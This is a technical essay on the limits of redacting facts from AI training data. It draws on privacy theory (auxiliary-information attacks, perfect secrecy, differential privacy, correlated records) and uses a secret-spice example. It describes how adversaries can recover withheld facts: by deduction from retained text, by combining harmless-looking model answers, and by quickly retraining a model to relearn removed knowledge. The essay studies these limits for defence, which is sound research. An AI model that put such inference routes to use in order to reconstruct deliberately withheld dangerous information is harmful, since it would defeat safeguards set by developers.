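Suppose that Terry Gross's exact height is a secret, and that a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and subtract. The clue reveals little without the database, and Gross doesn't even need to be in the database for this to work. The general result needs four premises:

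| Premise | Height example | Training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| The data teach users something they could not easily guess | Average heights by nationality | True of any useful model |
| There is a secret to find | Gross's height | The withheld fact |
| The data alone do not reveal the secret | Averages do not give one woman's height | True if redaction has worked so far |
| The adversary has a clue that links the secret to the data | "Two inches shorter than the average" | Depends on the user |

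The proof shows that a suitable clue always exists. Suppose the secret is 1011, and anyone can work out the bits 0110 from the published data. An accomplice who knows both strings compares them position by position, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, which gives the clue 1101. If the bits from the published data are random, the clue alone fits all 16 possible secrets equally well. But anyone who also has 0110 can compare it with the clue in the same way and recover 1011.

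Real answers aren't perfectly random, so Dwork and Naor use a standard technique to extract nearly random bits from them. The answers must have at least three times as many bits of min-entropy (a measure of how hard they are to guess) as the secret has bits, plus a margin. A second version of the theorem covers databases that give only approximate answers, so modest noise doesn't prevent the attack. The attack needs little computing beyond ordinary use of the database.

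The fourth premise is the most doubtful for a training corpus. Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived", and an accomplice who can compute such a clue already knows the secret and could reveal it directly. However, ordinary remarks can have the same effect. If someone mentions that the secret spice also flavours imitation maple syrup, a person who knows nothing about food learns little, but a model trained on general text about food could identify the spice as fenugreek. Deleting every document about the sauce would not prevent this, just as leaving Gross out of the database would not protect her.

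A useful model therefore can't come with a guarantee that holds for all auxiliary information. A developer can specify which auxiliary information the guarantee covers, or limit only what particular records add, as differential privacy does. The guarantee for complete redaction also covers only particular records.

### Perfect secrecy for independent records

Under stronger assumptions, an owner can publish part of a database and reveal nothing at all about another part. Miklau and Suciu (2004), in *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange*, adapted Claude Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy for this purpose. A secret is secure if, for every possible value of the secret and every possible publication,

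chance of that value, given the publication = chance of that value beforehand.

Their small example uses two sauces, red and green, and two spices, mustard and fenugreek. Four records are possible, each stating that one of the sauces contains one of the spices. Each record is in the database with probability one half, independently of the others, so there are 16 equally likely databases.

| What the owner publishes | What should stay secret | One possible secret | Chance before | Chance after |
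|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sauces contain mustard | Which sauces contain fenugreek | Only the red one | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Which sauces contain any spice | Which spices are in use | Only fenugreek | 3/16 | 1/3 |

In the top row, the published list depends only on the mustard records and the secret only on the fenugreek records, so the list doesn't change the probabilities. The bottom row is less safe, even though the publication doesn't name any spice. If the list contains only the green sauce, just three databases remain possible: mustard alone, fenugreek alone, or both.

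Miklau and Suciu proved a general test. A record is critical to a question if there is some database in which deleting that record changes the answer. The secret is secure, whatever the probabilities of the records, exactly when no possible record is critical to both the secret and the publication. It follows that publications that are each secure separately are also secure together. This property would make it safe for a redactor to check documents one at a time, but the inventory and the interview showed that this isn't safe for ordinary text.

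The difference is that the theorem assumes independent records, which Miklau and Suciu acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose everyone knows that each sauce contains at most one of the two spices. Publishing that the red sauce contains mustard then reveals that it contains no fenugreek. Knowing the size of the database is even more damaging, because no secret is perfectly secure if an adversary knows how many records there are, or even just a minimum or maximum number. For example, if there are exactly two records and the mustard list names both sauces, neither sauce contains fenugreek. The label on the secret sauce gives away this kind of information, because it shows that exactly one ingredient is left to identify.

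### No free lunch

Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that no method can guarantee both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data arose. Suppose ten relatives share a house and always catch the same infections. A differentially private count of infections with ε = 0.5 can shift an adversary's odds about one person by a factor of at most 1.65 if that person's record varies independently of the others. But the relatives' ten records change together, so by group privacy the count can shift the odds about any one of them by a factor of up to e⁵, or 148.

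They also defined a stricter standard, free-lunch privacy, which limits the leakage about each entry however the entries are related. To meet it, a method must produce nearly the same results from any two databases, even two with nothing in common, so the results can't be very useful.

*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) argues that differential privacy needs independent records only if it is read as a limit on everything an adversary can infer about someone. Differential privacy limits the effect of the person's own record, whether or not other records are related to it. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) likewise says that differential privacy leaves out inferences from other people's data by design.

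Redaction controls the effect of particular documents, so its guarantee is weaker than an inferential one, which would limit what the model can work out from the remaining documents. A patient deciding whether to join a medical study may reasonably care only about the effect of joining, but a developer who withholds a dangerous method needs the inferential guarantee, because an attacker can use the method whether the model learned it from a manual or worked it out from other documents.

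Free-lunch privacy and differential privacy both describe a worst case. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) shows that the actual leakage can be noticeably smaller than ε when the dataset is highly unpredictable. This is somewhat reassuring for hard-to-predict facts such as telephone numbers, but much less so for facts that the surrounding text makes easy to predict.

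### A guarantee for redaction when the links are known

Redaction can provide an inferential guarantee if the developer knows exactly how the records are related. In *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation*, Massny, Bitar and colleagues (2026) studied a sequence in which each record is 0 or 1 and depends directly only on the one before it. They asked how many further records an owner has to redact to limit what the rest reveal about a record someone wants removed.

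Suppose each day's record matches the previous day's with 90% probability, and the owner deletes the record for day 0. The record for day 1 can still change the odds about day 0 by a factor of 9. The influence fades with time:

| First day the owner keeps | Largest change in the odds about day 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 |

Once the first retained day is known, later days add nothing. The owner therefore has to delete four extra records to keep the factor to about 2, and nine to keep it to about 1.2.

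When one value reveals more than the other, deleting only the revealing value would give it away, since every gap would stand for that value. Massny and colleagues' method always deletes the revealing value within a certain window and sometimes deletes the other value at random, so a gap could stand for either value. Among methods that treat each record separately, theirs keeps the most data for a given limit on leakage.

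This is a formal guarantee for redaction, and it holds whatever the adversary's computing power. But it requires the exact probabilities that connect the records, and nobody has these for the documents in a training corpus. The proof also covers only a simple chain, while a fact in text can be connected to thousands of others in many ways.

### When no uncertainty remains

The guarantees of Miklau and Suciu and of Massny and colleagues depend on keeping an adversary uncertain, which is impossible if the retained corpus entails the target fact. For example, if the corpus contains the label, the inventory and the interview, and all three are accurate, no uncertainty about the spice remains. An adversary with unlimited computing power could try every derivation until one reached the answer, so no one can prove that its success rate is below 100%, even if the developer deleted every direct statement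 of the fact.

The developer can remove more of the supporting facts until some uncertainty returns. Otherwise, the only guarantee left is a bound on the computation an attacker needs, such as a proof that finding the derivation takes more computing power than any attacker has. Better models, such as those behind the mathematical discoveries of 2026, would weaken the protection by finding derivations with less computation.

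One could object that cryptography depends on bounds of this kind and works well. An encrypted message usually determines its own contents, since only one key turns it into readable text, but finding the key takes too long. Cryptographers haven't proved that their ciphers are hard to break either. They rely on assumptions that have survived years of attempts to refute them.

However, cryptographers can choose how hard a key is to find. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a billion billion of them per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If computers become a thousand times faster, adding ten bits to the key makes the search take about as long as before. A developer can't make a scientific fact harder to derive in this way. The key is also random, so other knowledge doesn't help anyone guess it, whereas scientists write textbooks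 partly to make derivations easier to follow.

The difficulty of deriving a withheld fact also often has a known upper limit, because someone has already made the discovery. For example, three physicists showed that designing a nuclear weapon takes at most about three person-years. Anyone who derives a withheld fact can publish it so that nobody has to derive it again, whereas breaking one encryption key normally exposes only what that key protects.

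Dwork and Naor also point out that a database, unlike an encrypted message, has no key to separate the intended reader from an eavesdropper, because the analyst who is supposed to learn from it may also be the adversary. The same is true of an open-weight model, which gives a chemistry student and an attacker the same weights.

Bounds on how much training a model needs to relearn removed information have a similar problem. Rosati and colleagues built a small model that contains no information about the target answers, yet relearns them in a single training update. Removing information therefore can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. A proof would also have to assume limits on how attackers can train the model.

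These are reasons to treat a bound on an attacker's effort as temporary, but it is still useful. If deriving a method would take an attacker ten years today, redaction provides a valuable delay, even if nobody can prove how long that delay will last.

### The cost in usefulness

A developer could aim for a guarantee on the model's answers instead of its training data. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies limits on how much forbidden information an adversary can gain from a model's answers, even when each answer looks harmless. It proves that any such limit also restricts how useful the model can be to honest users.

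The simplest method they analyse randomly returns an empty answer some of the time. If the limit allows a real answer only 30% of the time, honest users get 30% of the usefulness they would otherwise get from those questions. Cleverer methods may do better, but Glukhov and colleagues derived an upper bound on usefulness that applies to all of them. This bound is tighter the more the information an honest user needs overlaps with what an attacker needs, so a guarantee about weapons may make a model worse at chemistry but need not make it worse at poetry.

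Their guarantee also requires the developer to specify what adversaries might already know, as Dwork and Naor's result would suggest. The proof concerns answers and doesn't measure how much redacting a corpus would reduce a model's usefulness. But the same conflict arises in redaction whenever honest users need the facts that help reconstruct the target.

### Redaction, noise and differential privacy compared

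The three protections cover different things, and a developer can combine them.

| | Redaction | Random errors in documents | Differentially private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The text that the developer removes | A single statement of a fact | A single training record |
| Unit | Document, passage or word | Document or statement | Record, such as VaultGemma's sequences of 1,024 tokens |
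| Assumptions | The filter finds every copy, and the remaining text does not imply the fact | Few documents state the fact, and the errors are independent | Few records contain the fact or evidence for it |
| Guarantee | The same model as training without the removed text, but no limit on what the rest implies | A limit for each document if the errors follow a known random rule, otherwise none | Changing one record makes any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, plus δ |
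| Main cost | Loss of harmless text and related knowledge | False information for honest users | A less capable model and more computing |
| How it fails | Missed copies, deduction, inference from hints, rediscovery, or text supplied in the prompt | Errors average out over many documents | The limit grows quickly when several records state or imply the same fact |
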